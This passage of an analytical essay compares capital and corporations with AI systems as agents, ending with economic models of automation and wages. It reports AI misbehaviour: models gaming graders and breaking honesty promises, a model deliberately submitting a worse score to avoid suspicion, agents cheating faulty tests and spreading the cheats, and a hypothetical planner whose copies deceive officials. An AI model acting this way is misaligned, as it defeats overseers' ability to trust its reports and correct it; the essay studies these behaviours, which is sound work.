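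Crowds have since done better. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that in 2025 more than 143,000 people drew with Carlsen, the world number one. They had five coaches, and on the fifth move they avoided giving away a piece by only 700 votes. Paul adds in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that the former champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten around 70,000 people in a similar game the year before. These results put a well-organised crowd at about the level of the best individual, a much smaller gain than Boeing gets from its engineers.

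Extra staff don't make anyone think faster, either. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers in about a tenth of the time one person would take, but they can't speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Negotiation has the same limit, since nobody can settle on the third reply before hearing the answer to the second.

A company also has few ways to make itself smarter, because it can't redesign its employees' brains. Arbital observes that very few companies have set up prediction markets, in which staff bet on future events, perhaps because the results often embarrass overconfident managers. Attempts at self-improvement tend to produce more bureaucracy. A company's members also want different things, so it sometimes behaves as if it wanted to survive and sometimes as if its executives were lazy. Arbital notes that even a tobacco company is made up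 entirely of people, who might object to being turned into paperclips.

Asking many people for ideas and keeping the best one helps, but each extra person adds less than the one before. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and people think independently. The best idea from 10 people will average about 115, from 100 people about 125, and from 1,000 people about 132. In practice the gain is smaller, because people with similar training tend to have similar ideas.

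A company also has to recognise the best idea, which can be as hard as producing it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to a human commentator but contributed greatly to its win. If an employee had suggested that move to a committee of strong players, they would probably have rejected it. A company can likewise miss an employee's excellent plan because its managers aren't skilled enough to see why it is good.

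Trial and error gets round part of this limit. Suppose managers at a gym chain reward the call centre for short calls and few cancellations. The staff try different telephone menus and keep whichever version improves the figures. After a few years, members who want to cancel get lost in the menu, although nobody set out to trap them or had to recognise the design as clever. This works for telephone menus because thousands of people call and a bad version costs little. It works much less well for rockets or mergers, where every failure is expensive.

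### A tax on profits

The differences between capital, a corporation and a planning machine are easier to see in an example. Suppose a government announces that the tax on profits will rise from 20 to 40 per cent next January.

Suppose the tax on profits is about to rise from 20 to 40 percent. Each investor works out separately how to respond. A planned factory that would earn 10 a year on every 100 invested would leave its owner with 6 after tax instead of 8, so he cancels it if he can get 7 elsewhere. Another investor goes ahead with a project that earns 15, because it will still leave her with 9. Some owners sell assets early to take their profits at the old rate, and others do nothing.

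Competition then gradually concentrates capital where the tax is lower, because firms there can reinvest more. A firm that reinvests 8 per cent a year more than doubles in size in ten years, while one that reinvests 6 per cent grows by about 80 per cent. The fall in investment may frighten the government into dropping the tax, even though none of these investors was trying to frighten it.

Investors would have had little reason to try to defeat the tax. Suppose they could do so by leaving some of their money idle, at a total cost of 1 billion, and that this would save them 5 billion. An investor who owns a thousandth of everything would contribute 1 million and gain 5 million if the plan worked. But her own million would hardly affect whether it worked, and if it did, she would gain the 5 million even if she hadn't contributed. She therefore does better by letting others leave their money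 idle, and every other investor has the same incentive.

Business lobbies exist partly to overcome this problem. Members' subscriptions pay for staff, who give the lobby its ability to plan and deceive. The staff can forecast the vote, find out which ministers are wavering, commission research that predicts job losses, and threaten closures that the members do not intend to carry out.

But the members have different interests. A company with large past losses to set against its profits may hardly care about the tax rate, and one whose rivals would pay more may quietly welcome the tax. If hundreds of companies have to approve a campaign, they will struggle to keep it secret. Arbital also points out that an executive may pass up a profit for the company for fear of being held personally liable. Similarly, a lobbyist who bribes a minister risks prison, while most of the tax saving goes to other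 people.

Suppose a single planner controls nearly all of the invested money through thousands of coordinated copies of itself. Its goal is to keep accumulating, and it has a world model, an internal representation of how things work that it uses to predict the effects of its actions. The campaign that made no sense for the small investor costs this planner 1 billion and saves it 5 billion, and it can't leave the campaign for others to pay for.

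The planner could also start long before the tax was announced. If it predicted that conspicuous profits would lead to a tax, it could make its profits look modest. Its copies could pose as unrelated investors, praise the tax in public, and keep building factories at a loss, so that officials would see no need for rules against moving money abroad. Then it could move all its money out on the same day. The planner could accept losses now for a larger gain later, but scattered investors would not, and a lobby could hardly keep all its members quiet about such a plan.

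Arbital lists perfectly cooperative copies among the possible differences between a superintelligence and a corporation, but this cooperation is an assumption. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that a copy of a model with a different initial prompt might have very different goals, and such copies might need something like a lobby of their own. The planner could also misjudge the minister, or meet a government that has a planner too. If real AI systems do have these features, corporations may change as well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) envisages fully automated corporations, whose AI agents might together form a group agent with aims distinct from those of its members. Such a company would not have the limits that come from employing people.

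### Describing capital as an agent

Carissimo and Korecki argue that we should study capital as one system, almost like an organism. They observe that most people want to protect the environment and avoid wars, yet capital keeps growing by damaging nature and selling arms. They concede that it also grows through investments that improve nature, and that trade does better in peacetime. Still, they see "something akin to a will of its own" in a process that no individual or group seems able to steer.

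The formal model uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by pursuing rewards. An agent is a rule that takes the history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment is a rule that takes the same history plus the chosen action and gives a probability for each possible next observation.

Ten propositions turn this into a model of capital. Capital comes in countable units, like cents. Each unit lets whoever controls it make certain observations and take certain actions, which vary with time and place. Actions can create new units and can permanently rule out some possibilities. People, companies and nations control sets of units, and those with larger sets have more agency. In Marx's spinning mill, the owner is the agent and his 27 shillings are the units. He observes the prices of cotton and yarn,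 buys materials, hires the spinner, and ends up with 3 new shillings.

Under the tenth proposition, every agent of capital aims to increase its units. The agent tries to maximise the sum of γᵗrₜ over all future years, where t is the number of years from now, rₜ is the number of new units it earns in year t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more short-sighted owners. If γ is 0.9, 100 units next year count as 90 today, and 100 units the year after count as 81.

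The model also measures coordination using entropy, which here means unpredictability. If two units move independently, and each is equally likely to end up in either of two places, the pair has 2 bits of entropy. If one owner always moves them together, the pair has 1 bit. The planner's money in the tax example would have much lower entropy than the same money held by scattered investors.

Carissimo and Korecki conclude that capital is artificially intelligent to the extent that the choices within it come from numerical optimisation rather than, say, an owner's ethics. Like an AI system, it can then process far more than any individual could. They don't attribute intentions to capital, and they warn against inferring intentions from the prices that such optimisation produces.

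Cognition can be spread over many parts. No neuron surveys the whole of a brain, so a defender of this view could fairly object to requiring that somebody in the market survey the whole of capital. But the parts of a brain jointly produce predictions that a person uses to reject an action before taking it. Cognition is unified when perceiving, reasoning and choosing form one connected process that serves one set of goals. Investors also make predictions and reject plans, but they do so for millions of separate sets of goals, and the process never compares possible futures for capital as a whole.

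Carissimo and Korecki assume that capital has agency rather than demonstrating it. The first proposition of their model is that capital is an "agential system," and the tenth stipulates its agents' goal. They acknowledge that their definition is self-referential, and they leave testing the model against economic crises and large transfers of wealth to later work.

It is also very easy to describe something as an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that we can say a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or that a broken thermostat has the goal of setting the room to the one temperature it always sets. Abel, who is also the first author of the work from which Carissimo and Korecki took their definitions, concludes with his colleagues that whether a system is an agent depends on choices the observer makes. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing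 Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would stop agency from being an objective feature of a system, and reserves agency for systems that process information in a particularly advanced way. On either account, capital can fit the equations for an agent, but this is weak evidence that it has a mind.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a more demanding test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent when treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent.

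When the countries used median voting, in which the middle vote wins, the method's errors were 88.6 per cent smaller than those from assuming pollution would stay the same. Under a more elaborate voting system they were 95 per cent smaller. But when a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the errors were 9.3 per cent larger. So whether the same people amount to something like an agent depends on the rules that connect them.

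The profits tax could similarly test whether capital behaves as a single agent. If it does, it will give up 1 billion to save 5 billion, but if capital is only a large number of separate owners, most of them will leave the sacrifice to others. Carissimo and Korecki's model fits both cases equally well, since it allows one owner to control all the units or millions of owners to share them. The model therefore shows that we can describe capital in the language of cognition, but not that capital has any cognition beyond that of the people and machines within it.

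### Which dangers need a mind

Deceiving an official in a new situation requires predicting what she will believe and what she will do as a result. Planning around resistance requires predicting opposition before it appears. Lobbyists can do both, and so could the imaginary planner, but capital as a whole can do so only through people or machines acting for some part of it.

Pollution doesn't require any such prediction. Suppose two dye works share a river. One spends 5 pence a yard treating its waste, while the other pours its waste into the water and sells its cloth 4 pence cheaper. Like the mill owners with old spindles, the owner of the cleaner works has to close or start dumping too. The river ends up dirty even if neither owner wanted that. Races to cut costs can weaken mine safety or the testing of new AI systems in the same way.

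Competition can also produce results that look cunning. The gym's telephone menu traps callers about as well as a swindler could. If a law bans one poisonous chemical, the firms that prosper may be those that already use another, equally poisonous one, which can look like a deliberate evasion of the law. But this happens only after the law is in place, and only through methods that somebody has already tried. Competition involves no plan to save a method for a better moment, so lawmakers have a chance to respond unless the damage is irreversible or spreads faster than they can act.

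Prices can restrain some harms, but they do it badly when everyone shares the loss. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing power to an unauthorised task. The more they divert, the more valuable the remaining computing power becomes in production, which discourages further diversion. But if diversion also raises the risk of a loss to everyone, this restraint weakens, because the loss would reduce the return to production more than it would reduce the agent's reward from diversion. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. This result is theoretical, but the river has a similar problem, because the price of the cloth doesn't include the cost of the dead fish.

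A mindless process can also produce things with minds. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced animals that plan and deceive. If companies earn more from AI systems that plan well, competition will favour those systems, whether or not anyone has considered what else they might plan.

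## Whether AI systems have unified minds and fixed goals

The imaginary planner that fought the profits tax could predict what ministers would do, never wavered from its goal, and had thousands of copies that cooperated perfectly. Researchers can test how closely real AI systems match this description by asking a model the same question hundreds of times, changing what it believes, or putting many copies of it to work together. They can't do any of this with capital. Their experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models act on predictions about the people and programs judging them, but also lose track of what they are doing in long tasks and pick up bad habits from one another.

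### What models can predict

A system may get the right answer by following a simple rule, so a right answer doesn't prove that it has a world model. For example, someone who carries an umbrella every day in November will often have it when it rains, even if they know nothing about the weather. To tell the difference, researchers look at cases where the simple rule would give the wrong answer.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on games where habit and evidence sometimes conflict. A key usually works, but sometimes the evidence favours a hammer. Before RL, the models hedged between the options in much the same way as in the text they had learned from. In all six versions of the training, RL moved their choices towards the better option where habit and evidence conflicted, even though they had won most of the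 rewarded games with the key. On new problems, RL closed between 74 and 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible strategy.

But the models' beliefs did not become more accurate. Suppose the evidence gives the hammer a 60 per cent chance of being the right tool. The best strategy is to pick the hammer every time while still allowing for the chance that the key is right. RL made the models more decisive, which moved them away from the correct odds. It also made them worse where the original model hardly ever tried the hammer, cutting the small probability of trying it by a quarter to a half. Training can't reward an action that a model never takes, just as competition can't favour a method that no firm has tried.

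Changing a model's beliefs and observing how its behaviour changes gives better evidence that models act on predictions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced coding tasks in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and finishing the job. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty.

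Both versions had the same tasks, so the late version must have acted on what it had learned about the grader. That knowledge is only a small piece of a world model, but an AI would need it to get round its supervisors. Højmark and colleagues also mention a case from Anthropic's account of its model Claude Mythos. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." To do that, it had to predict what an inspector would believe, which capital as a whole cannot do.

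Long tasks also require a system to keep a plan going. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce a fault, such as deception, in a smaller model. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It chose an idea after reading earlier research, trained the smaller model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The best scores climbed steadily for all ten faults. But every attempt was a fresh session, and the agents relied on memory files and shared records to know what they had already tried. A planner trying to outlast a hostile government would also not get a clear score after each attempt, so this is weak evidence that current systems could carry out such a plan.

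### Stable goals or random errors

A system that predicts well could still have no goal that it pursues for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently aim at the wrong thing or because they are a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no purpose at all. They generally ran a model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

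error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence."

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is zero, and it behaves as though 13 were its goal. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its bias is zero, its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 100 per cent. If a model alternates between 10 and 16, its squared bias and variance are both 9, and its incoherence is 50 per cent. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on probabilities.

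The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were much more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, its answer changed almost every time.

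Larger models were not reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the trend on those questions was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

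That conclusion goes beyond what the measurements show. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model's behaviour becomes steadier. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, even though total error falls from 18 to 5. Random errors also don't show that a system lacks a goal. A weak chess player may make different mistakes in each game while trying to win all of them. Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tests were sound, and they worry that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve.

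Random error is also fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, its variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while its bias stayed the same. Averaging nine answers would reduce a variance of 9 to 1. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) gives contrary evidence, using a different measure of coherence. The researchers tested whether models' stated preferences across many scenarios fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. No utility function fits a model that prefers peace to wealth, wealth to fame, and fame to peace. They also tested whether models treat uncertain outcomes consistently. For example, a model that scores one outcome at 10 and another at 0 should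 score an even chance of either at 5. More capable models had more coherent preferences, which suggests that models may develop values that nobody deliberately gave them.

Both results can be true. A model may rank outcomes consistently when asked and still stray from its task over two hundred steps. Its answers may also be a poor guide to what it will do once it has tools and a job to finish. Sonnet 4's changing answers about disconnection are harder to reconcile with stable values, but they concern one model and one question.

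Capital is steadier than these models in one respect. Competition keeps it expanding even when some owners lose interest in profit. By contrast, a model that can predict what its grader wants may still answer the same question differently each time.

### Many agents with the same weights

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, might first appear in groups of more limited agents with complementary skills. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. For example, a group of agents might handle a land purchase that none of them could handle alone, with one agent reading the contracts and paying two others to search property records and value the land. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will appear as a single system.

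Such a group would look much more like Hayek's tin market than like the planner. Tomašev and colleagues propose to make it safer by having agents trade in closed or partly closed markets, with audits, reputations and human oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that these economies can also arise without anyone designing them. If one arose this way with fully open borders, which the paper treats as the default, AI agents would be taking part in the existing human economy. This is close to Farrell and Shalizi's view of AI as one more social technology, except that many of the participants would be machines.

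Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how agents influence one another in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The agents were given programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could submit the correct code anyway, report the fault, or write code that cheated the test, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. If the record showed a cheat that had passed, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

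One of the experiments varied the number of accepted cheats that agents could see. The figures are the percentages of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

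Rejecting the cheats had a limited effect. In one experiment an AI reviewer accepted only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to pass by doing it, and that a rejected cheat still shows them the method.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. When the honest agents kept quiet, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

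This resembles the race between the two dye works, but the cause is different. The owner of the cleaner works had to start dumping or go out of business, while an honest agent would only have failed a test. The agents were also easier to correct. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12 per cent. In a smaller experiment, one cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning would not have helped the owner of the cleaner works, because his rival would still have sold cheaper cloth.

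All of these tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Similar things have happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were proving theorems with a proof checker. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven claim became trivially true, and it saved the trick in its memory for future runs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. Soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

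It is hard to tell from such cases how much the agents influenced one another. In another incident, agents shared exploits on a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Many AI agents will also share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that largely determine how it responds. Thousands of agents can be copies of one model, and they tend to make the same mistakes, whereas two competing mills have different managers who make different mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises this problem for AI agents that do safety research, since agents with the same weights, training and data can all be wrong in the same way. If ten inspectors each miss a fault one time in ten, all ten will miss it only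 once in ten billion times if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies that fail on exactly the same cases. Taking a vote among the copies doesn't help, for the same reason that averaging o4-mini's answers did not reduce its bias.

Shared weights might also help copies to act together. Each small investor in the tax example did best by leaving the sacrifice to others. A copy that expects every other copy to reason as it does might conclude that if it leaves the sacrifice to others, they all will too, and so it might make the sacrifice. But the agents in Vaid's networks were all copies of gpt-5.6-luna, and some cheated while others did not, depending largely on what their neighbours had done.

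Shared weights also let a developer who trains a fault out of a model correct every copy running on the new weights at once, whereas a regulator who wants to improve a thousand firms has to get each of them to change.

### Aims that developers can edit

Capital's aim of profit comes from competition, so there is no text that anyone could amend to change it. If a law makes it expensive to dump dye in a river, the dye works will look for profit in some other way. Founders can give their company a charitable purpose, but this changes only that company, and rivals may take its customers. AI developers, by contrast, write down what they want a model to aim at, and if they dislike the result they can revise the text and train the model again. This difference favours human control of AI.

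OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers who build on the models, and then users, direct them within those boundaries.

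Developers can't give a model an aim just by writing it down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that the company is exploring training methods to help them do so.

Training can already reduce faults such as deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on ten faults, including these three. For each fault, the best method improved a small open model on a test that the agents had not seen. The improvement carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent.

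The comparison with humans gives the agents an advantage, because the 28 researchers who supplied ideas could not revise them after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. All ten faults also already had several good tests. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not generalise, so this approach may not work for a fault that nobody knows how to measure.

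In some ways, training is closer to competition than to writing. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how a training loop can run many instances of a model, carry forward those whose actions earn a reward, and drop the rest. Customers select in a similar way when they give their next job to the instance that completed the last one. Unlike the owners of the mills, developers can decide what the training loop rewards, although commercial pressure influences their choice. But developers may also get traits they never chose to reward.

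Suppose a model writes 100 answers to coding problems, of which 50 are correct. Forty of the correct answers and ten of the wrong ones also flatter the user, so half of all the answers are flattering. If training keeps only the correct answers, 80 per cent of those that remain are flattering, although nobody rewarded flattery. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this effect with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average of a trait is

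Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, w is 1 if training keeps the answer and 0 if it drops it, and w̄ is the average of w. In the example, the covariance is 0.15 and w̄ is 0.5, so flattery rises by 0.3, from 50 to 80 per cent. If flattery had been more common among the wrong answers, it would have declined. If no answer had been flattering, training could not have changed it.

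Developers can partly predict such changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula in which the speed at which reward rises during training is proportional to how much the rewards for a model's different answers vary, so reward stops rising once all the answers earn the same. The researchers fitted the formula's one constant on a single training run and used the formula to predict the gains in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. They also found that changes to what they rewarded accurately predicted which misbehaviour would disappear.

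An interest in the reward itself is one of the more dangerous traits that training could strengthen. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model may behave exactly like one that shares their aims, and training cannot penalise it. The invented documents reveal the difference by making what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want. The two copies of an early version of o3 broke their promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time, a gap of 16 percentage points, and the gap for the late version was 78 points.

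Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 also tended to follow the grader's preferences more, even on matters as small as whether to use double quotation marks. In a separate test on an open model, gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. The versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so we can't tell from these results how often the model OpenAI released would behave this way.

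*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation, based on a simplified mathematical model. Suppose developers train a model on 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick for scoring well. Each trick earns a reward in only one kind of task, but reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, can earn one in all of them. More varied training therefore increases the advantage of reward-seeking, which can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. This is a problem because varied training is also a standard way to stop models from relying on narrow tricks.

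The explanation still needs testing on large models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a way to measure the pressures involved. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to identify which parts of training make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause.

Training can even produce something like the merchant's interest in money for its own sake. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) studied agents that could see a running measure of their success, such as a balance or a score. After reinforcement learning, the agents neglected their real task to chase the displayed payoff, even in kinds of task they had not trained on. Marx's merchant was under pressure from his rivals to keep accumulating, but these agents learned to do it in training, and whoever runs them could hide the balance or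 train them differently.

Developers have to find out what a model's aim is before they can correct it, and the model's behaviour can make that difficult. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised a conflict between the grader and users as a test and sided with users for that reason. Training against bad behaviour may also teach a reward-seeking model only what graders dislike in that setting. Some models might seek approval to protect another objective, for example by avoiding changes to their weights. Such a model would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect that objective, so developers would have to find and correct it before then.

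## Capital's need for human workers and managers

Capital has always had to work through people whom its owners cannot directly change, and this has given those people some power over it. A mill owner who dislikes what his foreman does can argue with him, pay him more or dismiss him, but then he needs another foreman. By contrast, the developer of an AI model can retrain it. If AI can do without human workers and managers, one of the main reasons for thinking that people can live with a powerful impersonal system does not apply to AI.

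### What people can refuse to do

Marx thought that capital acts only through people who carry out its role. He points out in *Capital Volume One* that goods cannot take themselves to market, so they need owners who agree to exchange them. An owner with a large workforce also needs other people to act for him. Marx compares the managers and foremen who give orders in capital's name to the officers and sergeants of an army.

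Any of these people can refuse to cooperate. Suppose the owner of the cleaner dye works decides to dump waste in the river. He needs a foreman to give the order, labourers to open the sluice at night, and a clerk to keep quiet about what the books show. If the foreman's family drinks from the river, he may refuse. The labourers can strike, the clerk can leak the books to a newspaper, and any of them can quit. The owner may find ways round this, but they will mean higher wages, delays or a risk of prosecution.

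Kulveit and colleagues describe similar checks throughout society. Workers can strike or choose a better employer, officials have some discretion in applying rules, and soldiers can refuse an order. These checks work best when an order would hurt much of the population, because many of the people carrying it out would be hurting themselves or their relatives.

Capital's need for workers and managers limits its power poorly when the harm falls on strangers. For decades, Lancashire's mills spun cotton that enslaved people had picked in America, and they had little trouble finding spinners. People also need their wages, and someone who does only a small part of a job may not feel responsible for the whole.

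Refusal is also more effective against a corporation than against capital as a whole. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

Employers have long looked for machines that would make them less dependent on workers who could refuse to work. Marx claimed that one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 purely to arm capital against workers' revolts. He put the self-acting mule, a spinning machine meant to break the power of skilled spinners, first among them. But the mule still needed minders, and those in Lancashire formed strong unions. Machines of this kind left owners dependent on a different group of workers, whereas the worry about AI is that owners may no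 longer need workers at all.

### Are firms limited to what people will do?

A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in an online discussion that bureaucracies and companies had been disempowering people long before AI. Another participant replied that AI is different because these organisations would no longer have to keep some humans happy and healthy enough to run them. That need had given people some bargaining power, although it had set no exact limit on how badly the organisations could treat them.

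The reader thought this left out several other limits. A company can do only what it can convince people to do, its directors have at least somewhat human aims, and its staff can expose wrongdoing or worry about breaking the law too blatantly. One author replied that the paper had already made this point about states, and that it clearly applied to companies. An organisation that runs on people can take only actions that people can think of and are willing to carry out.

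They agreed about the limits but not about what losing them would mean. The reader argued that removing the last humans from decisions would be a traditional alignment failure, in which a machine has the wrong goals. But if AI agents replaced the foreman, the labourers and the clerk at the dye works and did exactly what the owner asked, the river would get dirty without any machine disobeying anyone. The only difference would be the absence of people who might have refused. If AI then replaced the owner as well, the machine's own goals would start to matter, and the reader's description would fit that last step much better.

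AI systems might also refuse orders, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it would not cheat in Vaid's experiments. But whoever trains a model can strengthen or weaken its tendency to refuse, and an owner who finds that tendency inconvenient can look for another model. Developers can easily edit an AI's aims, which helps them correct a dangerous system but would also help an employer remove a useful objection. Human foremen also differ in which orders they will refuse, while copies of one model may all comply with the same order.

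### How easily machines replace people

Whether owners can do without workers depends partly on cost. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how much firms change the amount of equipment per worker when wages change relative to the cost of equipment. If a 1 per cent rise in relative wages leads firms to use 2 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5 per cent more, it is 0.5. Capital and labour are called gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

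The usual formula for an economy in which this elasticity stays constant is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital in production. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r). If competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, capital's share of income is

aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

and labour gets the rest.

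Suppose a is 0.35, L stays at 1, and K rises from 1 to 10. At the start, capital's share is 35 per cent whatever the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1, so the top of the fraction becomes 0.35/10, or 0.035, the bottom becomes 0.685, and capital's share falls to about 5 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5, so the top becomes 0.35 times the square root of 10, or about 1.11, the bottom becomes about 1.76, and capital's share rises to about 63 per cent.

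| | K = 1 | K = 10, elasticity 0.5 | K = 10, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.46 | 3.09 |
| Capital's share | 35% | 5% | 63% |
| Owners' income | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.94 |
| Workers' income | 0.65 | 1.39 | 1.14 |

When the elasticity is 0.5, the owners have ten times as much capital but only about a fifth of their former income. There are too few workers to use the extra machines, so each machine earns very little, while each hour of work becomes more valuable. No owner wants this result, but each may still gain by adding to their own capital.

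### When a smaller share means lower wages

In the last column, workers' share of output falls from 65 to 37 per cent, but their wages are about three-quarters higher because output is much larger. In this formula, more capital on its own never lowers wages. Even if machines were perfect substitutes for people, adding more of them would leave wages unchanged.

Wages can fall if technology changes what machines can do. Suppose machines take over so much of the work that a rises from 0.35 to 0.65, while K and L both stay at 1. Output stays at 1, but wages fall from 0.65 to 0.35. This is an extreme case of what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much.

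If capital then grows to 10 and the elasticity is 2, wages recover to 0.84, which is more than workers earned at the start. But if a had risen to 0.9, wages would be only 0.29 with the same capital, although output would be almost nine times its original level. So whether wages recover depends on whether investment raises the value of the remaining human work faster than machines take work away.

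Wages can also fall if AI competes with people for the use of other equipment. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI separately from ordinary physical capital, such as buildings and machinery. Adding AI makes human workers more productive, but it also leaves less ordinary capital for each worker, human or artificial. In this model, adding AI reduces labour's share of income once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1, but it still raises wages until the elasticity reaches about 3, above which wages fall.

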